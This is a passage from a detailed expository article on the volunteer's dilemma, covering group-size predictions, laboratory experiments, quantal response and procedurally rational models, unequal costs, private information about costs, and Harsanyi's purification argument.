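This is the formula for the volunteer's dilemma with the roles of yielding and holding out swapped. With r = 0.2, a household on a street of two should save water if it thinks its neighbour is more than 20% likely to do the same. On a street of ten, it needs to be about 84% confident in each of the others, and on a street of fifty about 97%. If it is 90% confident in each neighbour, and they decide independently, it should save water on the street of ten but not on the street of fifty.

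If the players trust one another completely, the probability of failure is zero at any group size. A larger group is more fragile because it has more members who might cause doubt, not because its members have a stronger incentive to leave the work to others. Reassurance can therefore help in this case. A research moratorium would be an example if one laboratory that carried on could do all the harm and every laboratory would lose more from that harm than it would gain by carrying on.

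The second condition is easy to overlook because the stag hunt assumes that c is less than b for everyone. At the meetings of the Antarctic Treaty states, a proposal passes only if no party blocks it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) model this rule in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* and find that the least willing party limits what the meeting can adopt, regardless of how many others object. In 2025 the meeting adopted a revised management plan for one emperor penguin colony while the parties still disagreed about special protection for the species. If a party would lose more from a measure than it would gain, confidence that the others will yield gives it no reason to do so.

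## Experiments and field studies on group size

Experiments usually support the equilibrium formula's first prediction, that each person yields less often in a larger group, but not its second, that larger groups fail more often. Goeree and Holt (2005) point out in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* that the second prediction is the one most people would find surprising.

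The second prediction is especially fragile in large groups. With r = 0.5, a group of 100 should fail about half the time, which requires each member to yield only about 0.7% of the time. If each yielded 5% of the time, the group would fail less than once in a hundred. A few unusually cautious, generous or confused people can therefore remove the group-size paradox.

### Groups of up to a hundred

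In 1995 the sociologist Axel Franzen asked 203 people whether they would yield in a game with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 20, 50 or 100 others. They answered by questionnaire, and afterwards he put them into groups and paid them. Goeree and Holt count his results as support for the first prediction, although Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, notes that the rate of yielding did not fall with every increase in group size. People yielded more often than they would in equilibrium, and Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reports that every group of more than nine succeeded.

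Kopányi-Peuker's own experiment had 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each made one decision, knowing the exact size of their group. If anyone yielded, everyone in the group received €10. Yielding cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others, so r was 0.5 or 0.8. The equilibrium columns below are calculated from the formula.

| Group size | Cost | Each yields, equilibrium | Each yields, observed | Group fails, equilibrium | Groups that failed |
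|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 35% | 11 of 33 |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 48% | 0 of 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 2% | 23% | 49% | 0 of 1 |
| 103 | €5 | 1% | 21% | 50% | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 72% | 19 of 32 |
| 15 | €8 | 2% | 11% | 79% | 0 of 6 |
| 39 | €8 | 1% | 23% | 80% | 0 of 1 |
| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 80% | 0 of 1 |

Groups of three with the lower cost, €5, behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts. Yielding should have become very rare in the larger groups, but in most of them about a fifth of the members yielded. There was also little support for the prediction that members yield less often as groups grow. At €5 the rate was lower in groups of 15 than in groups of 3, but the difference was only weakly significant, and at €8 there was no steady trend. The higher cost significantly reduced yielding only in groups of three.

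All sixteen groups of 15 or more succeeded, though this was partly luck. At €8, people in groups of 15 yielded 11% of the time. A group of 15 yielding at that rate will fail about one time in six, so one failure among the six such groups would have been no surprise. Luck matters much less in the groups of 39 or more. There were only four of them, but at the yielding rates observed in them, such groups should fail less than once in ten thousand times.

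People who yielded in these large groups gave up €5 or €8 for nothing, since somebody else was almost certain to yield. The groups still earned far more than the equilibrium payoff. In the groups of 15 with the higher cost, the average payoff was about €9.12, compared with €2 in equilibrium.

In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had yielded agreed more strongly that they wanted to secure some earnings for themselves than that they wanted to make everybody better off. This resembles Harsanyi's argument that a player may as well take the guaranteed b − c. Those who held out mostly said they expected others to yield.

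*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) cites a second large experiment, by Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter. Together, the two studies cover groups of up to 300 people. In both, differences in size among very large groups did not affect behavior.

### Twenty rounds of practice

People who play only once have no chance to learn, and Kopányi-Peuker suggests that repetition might have reduced the excess yielding. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Each player received 1 if somebody yielded and 0.2 if nobody did, and yielding cost 0.2. The gain b was therefore 0.8, and r was 0.25.

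Individuals yielded less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups also failed less often, so the paradox did not appear within twenty rounds. According to Guha, the larger groups usually contained some people who always yielded and others who never did, while people in smaller groups more often varied their choices.

Small groups can also do worse than the formula predicts. A 2018 experiment by Healy and Pate focused on players with unequal costs, but it included groups with equal costs and r again at 0.25. Guha reports that players yielded 51% of the time in pairs and 26% in groups of six, compared with equilibrium rates of 75% and 24%. If people chose independently, these rates imply that pairs failed 24% of the time and groups of six 17%. The paradox disappeared here because pairs yielded much less often than predicted, while groups of six did only slightly better than predicted.

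### Quantal response equilibrium

Goeree and Holt explain such results with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in this model usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and they do so less often when it would reduce their payoff more. Each player also takes into account that the others behave this way. The apparent errors may partly reflect motives that the experimenter cannot see, such as a sense of duty that varies from day to day.

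In the most common version, the odds that a player yields are

p / (1 − p) = e^(λD), where D = b × q^(n−1) − c.

D is the average advantage of yielding over holding out, and λ measures how strongly people respond to it. If λ is zero, people choose as if by tossing a coin. As λ grows, their behaviour approaches the ordinary mixed equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues estimated λ at 11.0, and *Application*, an online textbook chapter that reanalyses their data with a different statistical method, puts it at 11.1. At that value, people choose the better option about three times in four when its advantage is 0.1, and about 97% of the time when its advantage is 0.3.

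In the ordinary mixed equilibrium D is zero, so a player with this kind of noise would yield half the time. Noise therefore moves the rate of yielding towards 50%. With r = 0.25, it lowers the rate in a pair, where the equilibrium is 75%, and raises it in a group of twelve, where the equilibrium is 12%. Each person in the larger group yields only a little more often, but across twelve people this makes failure much less likely.

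In very large groups, noise in people's choices keeps the rate of yielding above zero, because the payoff from holding out never exceeds the payoff from yielding by more than the cost of yielding, c. With the estimated λ and c = 0.2, each person still yields about 10% of the time however large the group is, so the chance of failure approaches zero as the group grows.

### Procedurally rational players

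Andreas Tutić proposed another explanation in 2014, based on an idea that Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein had published in 1998. A "procedurally rational" player tries each option once and then keeps the one that gave the better result, rather than calculating what the others will probably do. According to Guha's summary, Tutić found that larger groups of such players succeed more often.

Such a player settles on yielding only if all the others held out when he tried holding out, which has probability q^(n−1). If everybody chooses in this way, the rate of yielding must satisfy

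p = q^(n−1).

The mixed equilibrium requires q^(n−1) to equal r, but here it must equal p, so the condition no longer includes the cost of yielding. The failure probability, q^n = q × p, falls towards zero as p does.

The next table compares the three models for the game that Goeree and colleagues used. The quantal response rates come from *Application*, and the other figures from the formulas.

| Players | Mixed equilibrium: yields / fails | Quantal response: yields / fails | Procedurally rational: yields / fails |
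|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% / 6% | 67% / 11% | 50% / 25% |
| 3 | 50% / 13% | 50% / 13% | 38% / 24% |
| 6 | 24% / 19% | 31% / 11% | 25% / 19% |
| 9 | 16% / 21% | 24% / 9% | 19% / 15% |
| 12 | 12% / 22% | 20% / 7% | 16% / 13% |

In all three models, individuals yield less in larger groups. As group size grows, failure rises throughout in the first model, rises slightly and then falls in the second, and falls throughout in the third. Evidence that individuals yield less in larger groups therefore does little to show which model is right.

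No model in the table fits every experiment. The quantal response figures come from the data of Goeree and colleagues, so a reasonable fit to that data is only weak evidence for the model. Individuals in that experiment also differed more than the simple model allows, and Goeree and colleagues then tried versions in which some people enjoy yielding or dislike yielding unnecessarily. The rule of trying each option once comes very close to the rates Guha reports from Healy and Pate, 51% in pairs and 26% in groups of six. No single value of λ in the quantal response model could produce both rates.

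Both models fit Kopányi-Peuker's large groups poorly. Procedurally rational players would yield about 7% of the time in a group of 39 and 3% in a group of 100, far below the observed rates. In the largest group, 21% yielded at a cost of €5. The noise model, with λ set to match that rate, predicts that about 11% would yield at €8, but 18% did. This gap between prediction and observation may be chance in a group of 92, but it was larger in the groups of 39, where 23% yielded at either cost.

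### Bystanders and victims

Psychologists have studied the first prediction since the 1960s as the bystander effect, the tendency of a person to help less when others could also help. The subject became famous after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, amid claims that almost 40 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Kopányi-Peuker notes that later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses.

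In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, participants heard what they thought was another person having an epileptic fit. Each participant seemed to be in a group of two, three or six people, counting the victim, but the others all worked for the experimenters. Participants were less likely to report the fit when they believed more people had heard it. Campos-Mercade, citing a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, calls this decline in individual helping one of the most robust findings in the field.

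Darley and Latané had only one real participant in each group, so they could not observe how often a whole group would have failed to help. According to Guha, Diekmann calculated from their results that somebody would have helped 99% of the time in a group of five, which corresponds to each person helping about 60% of the time. The calculation assumes that witnesses decide independently, which may be wrong when they can see one another. A witness who sees others doing nothing may conclude that there is no emergency, so everybody may fail to act for the same reason.

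Campos-Mercade designed a laboratory version in which bystanders knew that help was needed. A computer gave 80 people fixed roles as bystanders or victims and matched each victim with one, two or four bystanders. The victim started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped, which cost that bystander 4 points, or one Danish krone. Bystanders received no money for a rescue, so b was how much they cared about the victim. In seven rounds they chose in advance how long to wait, and in seven more they decided in real time.

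| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims without help, choice in advance | Victims without help, running clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 7% | 13% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 2% | 8% |

The first prediction held, although the difference between 25% and 29% could easily be chance. The second failed, because victims with more bystanders were more likely to get help. Campos-Mercade argues that a weaker sense of responsibility would have led more people to refuse. Instead, the main change was that people waited longer, apparently hoping somebody else would act first, as players do in a volunteer's dilemma that unfolds over time.

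The delay matters if the damage is greatest at the start. A lone bystander helped immediately 61% of the time, but somebody in a group of two or four did so only 34% of the time. On average, the larger groups still helped slightly sooner, because fewer victims had to wait until the end, but the difference was not statistically significant. Waiting can also end in failure. In a 2017 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, groups of three had two minutes for somebody to yield. About 84% of the groups succeeded, roughly two thirds of them only in the last moments.

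*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar contrast in a modified dictator game, in which people choose whether to give money to a recipient who has no say. Individuals gave less often when others could also give, but recipients were better off.

### People who always or never yield

Campos-Mercade attributes the better results of larger groups to differences between people. About 30% of his bystanders consistently refused to help, whatever the size of the group. A victim whose only bystander is one of them gets no help. The chance that every bystander is one of them falls to 9% in a group of two and 0.8% in a group of four, close to the observed rates at which nobody helped, 7% and 2%.

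This explains why a second or third person can be useful, but not why very large groups do so well. Suppose r = 0.2, and players know that 30% of people never yield but not who they are. The other 70% compensate by yielding more often, so in groups of three or more, the overall rate of yielding is the same as in the ordinary equilibrium. The chance of failure falls from 30% for one person to 9% for two or three, then rises to 17% for ten. Campos-Mercade avoids this difficulty by assuming that bystanders know how many willing people are in their group, which he admits may sound unrealistic.

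He also suggests that victims should prefer a small group if nearly everybody is willing to help. With r = 0.2 and only 2% of people unwilling, one person alone fails to help 2% of the time, while a pair fails 4% of the time because the willing people rely on each other.

Large groups are safer if they contain people who yield regardless of what they expect from others. Campos-Mercade cites an experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues in which between 15% and 36% of the participants helped because they wanted to be the helper themselves. Guha suggests another type of person, who judges each option by its worst possible result and so always makes the safe choice, which is to yield. Guha concludes that a group is certain to succeed once it is large enough. That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that every group contains exactly the same share of such people as the population. If they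 make up a fifth of the population, a random group of five has about a one-in-three chance of containing none.

The paradox should disappear in large, randomly formed groups if some people always yield. Suppose a fifth of people do, everybody else knows this, and r = 0.2. In groups of up to eight, the others adjust how often they yield, and the failure rate rises with group size as usual, reaching 16% with eight players. In groups of nine or more, the others never yield, but the overall rate of yielding stays at 20%, so failure becomes less likely as the group grows. The failure rate falls to 11% with ten players, 4% with fifteen and less than 0.02% with 39.

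The same assumption accounts for most of Kopányi-Peuker's results. It implies that 29% will yield in groups of three at €5 and 20% in all the other groups, which would explain why the cost mattered only in the smallest groups. The only result far from these predictions is the 11% who yielded in groups of 15 at €8. However, the one-fifth figure comes from the same data, so this is not an independent test. The assumption also does not explain why Healy and Pate's pairs yielded so rarely.

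### What carries over to a few large organisations

The reassuring results for groups of 15 or more have little bearing on a decision among three or five large organisations. Small groups failed often in these experiments. About a quarter of pairs failed at the rates Guha reports from Healy and Pate, and a third of Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three failed at the lower cost and 59% at the higher one. Adding a few players to such groups may reduce failures without making them rare.

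A large group of strangers benefits from the chance that one of them is unusually willing to make a sacrifice for the others. That chance may be lower among organisations if competition for money and customers removes those that often make such sacrifices. Organisations may also decide less impulsively than a student with two minutes to choose. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, the odds of yielding for people with an economics background were less than half those for other participants, after allowing for other measured differences. If boards and their advisers reason in a similar way, the mixed equilibrium may describe them better than it describes students. This is only a guess from individual behaviour, since none of these experiments had organisations as players.

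The stakes also differ, since participants could lose at most a few euros by yielding, while an organisation might lose its market position. A larger cost need not change r if the benefit grows in proportion, but a person who gives up €5 out of kindness or caution may not risk a company's future for the same reasons. On the other hand, a few organisations that know one another can talk, watch what the others do and make agreements. Kopányi-Peuker's participants could do none of these things.

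In all the volunteer's dilemmas described above, only one person had to yield, so a single unusual person could save the group. If three of five organisations must yield, and each independently yields 20% of the time, the group will fail 94% of the time, compared with 33% if only one must yield.

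## Unequal players and whether the strongest yields

Five organisations, or the households on a street, rarely all have the same amount to lose by yielding. Suppose one of three households keeps the electricity company's number beside the telephone, while the other two would have to search for it. In the mixed equilibrium, the household with the number is the least likely of the three to call, even though it seems the obvious one to do it.

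Each player i now has his own cost ratio rᵢ, his cost cᵢ divided by his gain bᵢ. All the ratios are still between 0 and 1, and the strongest player has the lowest. He may be strong because his cost of yielding is low or because his gain is high.

### Why the strongest yields least in the mixed equilibrium

Each player is indifferent when the chance that all the others hold out equals his own cost ratio. For three players, this means that

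q₂ × q₃ = r₁, q₁ × q₃ = r₂ and q₁ × q₂ = r₃.

Multiplying the three equations gives (q₁ × q₂ × q₃)² = r₁ × r₂ × r₃, because each q appears twice. The failure probability, q₁ × q₂ × q₃, is therefore the square root of the product of the ratios. Dividing it by q₂ × q₃, which equals r₁, leaves q₁. With n players each q appears n − 1 times, so the general solution is

qᵢ = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/(n−1)) / rᵢ.

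Diekmann published this formula in 1993. The numerator is the same for every player, so the player with the lowest ratio of cost to benefit is the most likely to hold out.

Each household gains 5 if somebody calls. Calling costs 0.5 for the household with the number and 1 for each of the others, so the ratios of cost to gain are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Their product is 0.004, and its square root is 0.063. The strongest household holds out 63% of the time and calls 37%. The other two each hold out 32% of the time and call 68%.

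This happens because each player's probability of calling has to keep the others indifferent between calling and staying silent. The household with the number will randomise only if there is a 10% chance that both neighbours stay silent, so each neighbour stays silent only 32% of the time. Each neighbour will randomise only if there is a 20% chance that the other two households stay silent. Since the other neighbour is silent 32% of the time, the household with the number has to be silent 63% of the time. In a group of two, each player holds out with a probability equal to the other's cost ratio. If one player's cost of yielding falls, his partner therefore yields more often, while his own probability of yielding stays the same.

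Outsiders still benefit from one player's low cost. If all three households had a ratio of 0.2, the street would stay dark 8.9% of the time. If one household's ratio falls to 0.1, that drops to 6.3%, because the other two call more often, which more than makes up for the strongest household calling less.

The formula fails when it gives a probability above 1. If the strongest household's ratio were below 0.04, its neighbours would each have to call more than 80% of the time to keep it indifferent. Neither would be willing to call that often, even if the strongest household never called, so there is no equilibrium in which all three randomise.

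Diekmann calls the result paradoxical. In his example, three people see somebody drowning in a lake and only one can swim, yet in the mixed equilibrium the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer. The example doesn't quite fit the model, because a person who would probably drown has a cost ratio above 1 and so is not in a volunteer's dilemma. But the conclusion is just as odd for one good swimmer and two poor ones.

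### The case for expecting the strongest to yield

The game also has three pure equilibria, each with a single caller. They now differ in total cost as well as in who pays.

| Outcome | Strongest household's payoff | Other households' payoffs | Chance of a dark street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 4.5 | 4 and 4 | 6.3% |
| Only the strongest calls | 4.5 | 5 and 5 | 0% |
| Only one of the others calls | 5 | 4 and 5 | 0% |

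When the players are identical, no pure equilibrium satisfies anonymity, the requirement that a rule not depend on how the players are numbered. Once costs differ, "the household with the lowest cost calls" meets that requirement. Thomas Schelling's idea of a prominent solution, one that stands out to everybody, also supports this rule.

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory reaches this equilibrium through risk dominance, a test of which of two equilibria is safer for players who are unsure which one the others have in mind. With two players, the test multiplies what each would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone. Suppose the players are the strongest household, which has the number, and one neighbour. If both expect the strongest household to call, it would lose 4.5 by staying silent and the neighbour would lose 1 by calling needlessly, so the product is 4.5. If both expect the neighbour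 to call, the neighbour would lose 4 by staying silent and the strongest household would lose 0.5 by calling needlessly, so the product is 2. The theory selects the equilibrium with the larger product, which in this game is always the one where the player with the lower cost ratio yields.

For larger groups, Diekmann cites a 1982 theorem by Selten and Werner Güth, which covers players whose costs are all different. He also prints Selten's sketch of a proof for one strong player among equally weak ones, where the strongest again yields. The same sketch covers one weak player among several equally strong ones, and there the theory selects the weak player. Because the strong players are indistinguishable, the weak one is the only player a theory can single out. Two good swimmers would thus leave the rescue to a poor one, which is bad advice. The theory's selection therefore depends as much on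 a player being distinguishable as on his being strong.

The economist Mancur Olson made a related argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the member who gains most from a shared good tends to bear a disproportionate share of the burden of providing it, so that the small exploit the great. Olson's largest member contributes because he would want the good even if he had to provide it alone, and the smaller members then have no reason to add anything. In a volunteer's dilemma, though, every player would yield if he knew that no one else would, so the small can exploit the great only if everybody expects the great to yield first. Experiments are needed to find out whether people expect this.

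### What people do when costs differ

Diekmann studied this question by giving 328 students at the University of Mannheim a questionnaire with one of ten versions of the game. Each version had a group of two or five players and a gain of 10 Deutschmarks if somebody yielded. He analysed the answers of the 301 students who correctly worked out their payoffs. In *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (Healy and Pate, 2018), 144 students in California played 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with new partners every round. Everybody gained $1 if somebody yielded, and each player's cost of yielding was either $0.20 or $0.60. In half the sessions, players knew the costs in their group. The table shows how often people yielded in pairs with unequal and known costs.

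| Experiment | Cost ratios | Stronger player, mixed equilibrium | Stronger player, observed | Weaker player, mixed equilibrium | Weaker player, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diekmann | 0.4 and 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Diekmann | 0.1 and 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| Diekmann | 0.2 and 0.8 | 20% | 84% | 80% | 7% |
| Healy and Pate | 0.2 and 0.6 | 40% | 92% | 80% | 16% |

In every row, the stronger player yielded more often, the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts. In Diekmann's experiment, even a difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was enough to produce this effect.

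The formula did much better at predicting how often pairs would fail. Diekmann did not match his participants with real partners, but pairs choosing independently at the observed rates would have failed 18%, 4% and 15% of the time in the three versions, compared with 20%, 5% and 16% in the mixed equilibrium. Leaving the job to the stronger player mainly avoided duplicated effort. With ratios of 0.1 and 0.5, both players would have yielded 18% of the time, compared with 45% in the mixed equilibrium. Pairs would still have failed at times because the stronger player sometimes did not yield and the weaker one seldom did.

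Healy and Pate's results suggest that a group can do better when some of its members become weaker. The observed rates imply that 24% of pairs failed when both members could yield for $0.20, but only 7% failed when one of them had to pay $0.60 instead. The higher cost made yielding harder for one player, but it also made it clear to both which of them should yield.

This works less well if several players are equally strong. In Healy and Pate's unequal groups of six, the three low-cost players yielded 53% of the time and the three high-cost players 6.5%. If the high-cost players never yield, the other three face a volunteer's dilemma among themselves, and the formula for identical players predicts that each will yield 55% of the time. The cost differences in effect reduced the group from six players to three, but didn't settle which of the three should act.

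Diekmann's groups of five behaved differently. The one strong player, with a ratio of 0.4, yielded 30% of the time, while the weak players, with a ratio of 0.5, yielded 56% of the time. The mixed equilibrium also has the strong player yielding less often, but it predicts rates of 1% for the strong player and 20% for the weak ones. The 56% comes from only 27 people, and Diekmann suspected it was a fluke because he had never seen so much yielding in three earlier experiments. The small difference in costs may also have been easy to overlook in a larger group. Healy and Pate mention a one-round experiment by Hillenbrand and Winter in which people with a cost of €4 yielded no more often than people with a cost of €5.

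A later study, *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013), found that groups with unequal costs came to rely on their strongest member to punish a wrongdoer, without any discussion. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) followed this up with 252 students in Zurich. A thief could take 50 units from each of two or five victims, and any one victim could pay to recover everybody's money. In some groups, this cost 25 whichever victim paid. In others, it cost 25 for one victim and 35 for the rest. Players changed roles and partners every round.

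With equal costs, victims acted 47% of the time in pairs and 24% in groups of five. With unequal costs, the strong victim acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in groups of five, and the weak victims almost never did. Over the last five of the 15 rounds, the strong victim acted 84% of the time in groups of five, close to the 90% in pairs. Przepiorka and Diekmann think players in the larger groups took longer to notice that one of them had a lower cost. They looked for this trend only after seeing the data and call it first evidence. Groups of both sizes recovered the money more often when costs were unequal, even though every victim but one then faced a higher cost.

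It is less clear why the strongest player acts. He loses less by yielding than the others do, which gives him a better reason to yield, but it also makes him stand out, and that alone might be enough to make him the one who acts. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that groups relied on the strongest member even when punishing cost him more than he got back, which suggests that standing out matters a good deal.

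These experiments support the prediction that one clearly strongest player will usually yield if everyone can see the costs. They provide less support when several players must yield. Przepiorka and Diekmann conjecture that if strength varied gradually, a group that needs k members to yield would settle on the k strongest, but they did not test this.

### Whether the strongest should yield

Players may expect the strongest to yield without thinking that he has a duty to. The argument for such a duty starts from the group's total loss, which on the street of three is 0.5 if the strongest household calls and 1 if another does. The strongest household gets 4.5 both in the mixed equilibrium and when it alone calls. So if the realistic alternative is that nobody knows who will act, asking it to call leaves it no worse off on average, gives each neighbour an extra 1 and removes the visitor's risk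 of tripping in the dark.

The argument that the strongest player should volunteer because he gives up the least is weaker when he is strong only because he has a lot to gain. Suppose a bakery on the street would lose 50 in a blackout and would give up 2 by calling. Its ratio is 0.04, which makes it the strongest player, but a household could make the same call and give up only 1. Asking the bakery to call therefore requires a different principle, that whoever benefits most should bear the burden. Olson's "great" members are often strong for the same reason as the bakery, so his claim describes who tends to bear the burden and does not show that the burden is small.

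One objection to the duty is that it is unfair. If blackouts are frequent, the same household has to call every time. It is still better off than if nobody called, but neighbours who never call are poorly placed to praise the arrangement as efficient. How the strongest player became strong also matters. Asking him to yield first is easier to defend if he grew strong through the activity that causes the danger than if he prepared for the danger when others did not. Under the 1992 United Nations climate convention, for example, countries should act according to their responsibilities as well as their capabilities.

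The other objection is that the equilibrium in which the strongest yields rewards what Diekmann calls the "strength of weakness". Suppose the household with the number convinces its neighbours that its telephone is broken. The neighbours then face a two-player dilemma and each calls 80% of the time, so the street stays dark 4% of the time. The household that pretended gets 4.8 on average instead of 4.5, while each neighbour's payoff falls from 5 to 4 and the visitor is at risk again. A player may also avoid becoming strong. A neighbour who could learn to call for 0.4 has no reason to do so if he would then be the one expected to call.

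But real weakness doesn't always help. If the household loses the number and its cost rises to 1, all three players are alike, and in the mixed equilibrium the household gets only 4. Looking weak helps a player only if somebody else then steps in often enough.

Compensation could answer both objections. If the three households split the 0.5 cost of the call equally, each gets about 4.83, slightly more than the strongest household could get by pretending its telephone is broken. The neighbours still do much better than in the mixed equilibrium. But they would have to know the call's true cost, which a household expecting compensation has a reason to exaggerate.

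## Private information about costs and resolve

A household on the dark street knows how much trouble a call would be for itself, but it usually has to guess how much trouble it would be for its neighbours. One may have the number on the fridge, while another has a crying baby to settle. If the trouble varies enough between households, larger groups can end up with nobody calling less often than small ones, even when everyone is selfish and calculates perfectly.

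### The cutoff rule

Suppose each player's cost is drawn independently from the same distribution, where F(c) is the probability that a player's cost is c or less. Each player knows only his own cost. His expected benefit from yielding is b times the chance that he is pivotal, which does not depend on his cost. If yielding is worthwhile at one cost, it is also worthwhile at any lower cost, so each player yields when his cost is below some cutoff c* and holds out when it is above.

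All the others hold out with probability (1 − F(c*))^(n−1). A player whose cost is exactly c* must be indifferent, which means that

b × (1 − F(c*))^(n−1) = c*.

As c* rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so only one shared cutoff can work.

Suppose b = 1 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that F(c*) = c*. For two players the condition is 1 − c* = c*, which gives a cutoff of 0.5. Neither player yields if both costs are above 0.5, which happens 25% of the time. The table compares this game with one where everybody has the average cost of 0.5 and everybody knows it.

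| Players | Cutoff, private costs | Failure, private costs | Each yields, known cost of 0.5 | Failure, known cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 24% | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 20% | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 14% | 7% | 46% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 5% | 1% | 49% |

With private costs, the cutoff is also the chance that each player yields. Individuals still yield less often in larger groups, but groups of two or more fail less often as they grow. A person alone would always yield, so adding a second player does raise the chance of failure. In a group of ten, a player with a cost of 0.5 yields only if there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else will. When costs are private, only players with costs below 0.18 yield, and an 18% chance is enough for them.

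Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that players may yield more often as they become less certain of one another's costs, and that if the uncertainty is great enough, success may become more likely as the group grows. Uncertainty can also make players yield less often. If two players each have a known cost of 0.25, they yield 75% of the time, but if their costs are private and spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, they yield only 67% of the time. When costs are spread symmetrically around their average, hiding them increases yielding only if players would yield less than half the time when everyone was known to have the average cost. In that case, the highest cost at which a player with private costs yields is below the average.

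### When somebody may find yielding almost free

As the group grows, the cutoff falls towards the lowest possible cost. If it stayed above that by a fixed amount, a fixed share of players would always yield. Someone in a large enough group would then almost certainly yield, so nobody with a positive cost would have a reason to.

The failure probability is (1 − F(c*))^n, which by the equation above equals (c*/b)(1 − F(c*)). In a very large group, almost nobody has a cost below the cutoff, so 1 − F(c*) is close to 1 and the failure probability approaches the lowest possible cost divided by b. This limit is zero only if the cost of yielding can be arbitrarily close to zero.

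| Players | Failure, costs 0 to 1 | Failure, costs 0.2 to 1 | Failure, costs 0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 7% |
| 3 | 24% | 31% | 13% |
| 5 | 20% | 29% | 16% |
| 10 | 14% | 26% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 20% |
| Limit | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The last two columns have the same limit but mostly move in opposite directions. When costs range from 0.2 to 1, a small group may contain only players with high costs of yielding, and adding players makes that less likely. When costs range from 0.2 to 0.3, new players rarely have much lower costs than the existing ones, so the group-size paradox returns. The lowest possible cost therefore determines how safe a very large group can be, but whether a few more players help also depends on how widely costs vary.

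Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) proved in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* that the average payoff at every cost rises or stays the same as the group grows, even where success becomes steadily less likely. Someone who yields gets b − c, and someone who holds out gets b − c* on average, so a lower cutoff benefits everyone whose cost is above it. With costs from 0 to 1, a player whose cost is 0.6 gets an average of 0.5 in a pair and 0.82 in a group of ten. In very large groups, everyone expects as much as the person with the lowest possible cost. Outsiders do not share this gain. When costs run from 0.2 to 0.3, moving from two players to fifty makes the players better off on average but nearly triples a visitor's risk of walking down a dark street.

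*The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho* (Bergstrom 2017) studies a similar problem, in which drivers come upon a stranded traveller one after another and each decides whether to stop. Suppose stopping takes half an hour, and each driver minds an hour of the traveller's waiting as much as losing half an hour of his own time. He is then indifferent between stopping and driving on if he expects the next helper in an hour. If four cars pass every hour, one driver in four stops, and if sixty pass, one in sixty does, so the traveller waits an hour on average in either case. The paper shows that when drivers are identical, the average wait is the same at all traffic levels above a threshold, which in this example is one car an hour.

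If some drivers lose more than others by stopping, each is still less likely to stop on a busier road, but help comes sooner. In the American Economic Association interview *Should I be a Good Samaritan?* (2017), Bergstrom explained that a busy road probably has somebody on it who loses little by stopping or is unusually sympathetic. The smallest loss among the drivers again limits how short the wait can be. If even the least hurried driver would lose ten minutes, the average wait cannot fall below twenty minutes.

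Some people may have a net cost below zero because they like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, found fewer such people when helping cost more. When helpers stayed anonymous, the estimated share of people with this preference was 22% at a cost of $1 and 15% at $4. When the group would learn who had paid, the shares were 36% and 19%. Counting on finding such a person would therefore be unwise where yielding costs thousands of times more.

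*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* reaches a related result for people who look things up and share what they find. Its model implies that having more contacts makes people better informed about facts that are easy to check but less informed about hard ones.

The analysis so far assumes that only one player needs to yield. If everyone must yield, the player with the highest cost of yielding matters instead. The player least worried about the danger also matters when any one actor can proceed alone.

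### Harsanyi's reading of the mixed equilibrium

When hidden differences in cost are very small, players behave almost as they do in the mixed equilibrium. On a street of two households with b = 5 and a known cost of 1, each household is indifferent between calling and staying silent, and calls 80% of the time. Now suppose each household's cost lies between 0.95 and 1.05, depending on how tired its members are that evening. A household then calls if its cost is below 1.029 and stays silent if it is above, so it has a definite reason for either choice. Its neighbour, who cannot see how tired it is, expects a call 79% of the time.

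If costs vary only between 0.995 and 1.005, the rate is 79.9%. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that mixed equilibria are limits of this kind in almost all games. Economists call this result purification.

This is a good defence of the mixed equilibrium, but it also limits where the group-size formula applies. The formula is nearly right when hidden differences are small, but when they are large, the same cutoff reasoning can lead to the opposite prediction about larger groups.

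### Asking who is willing

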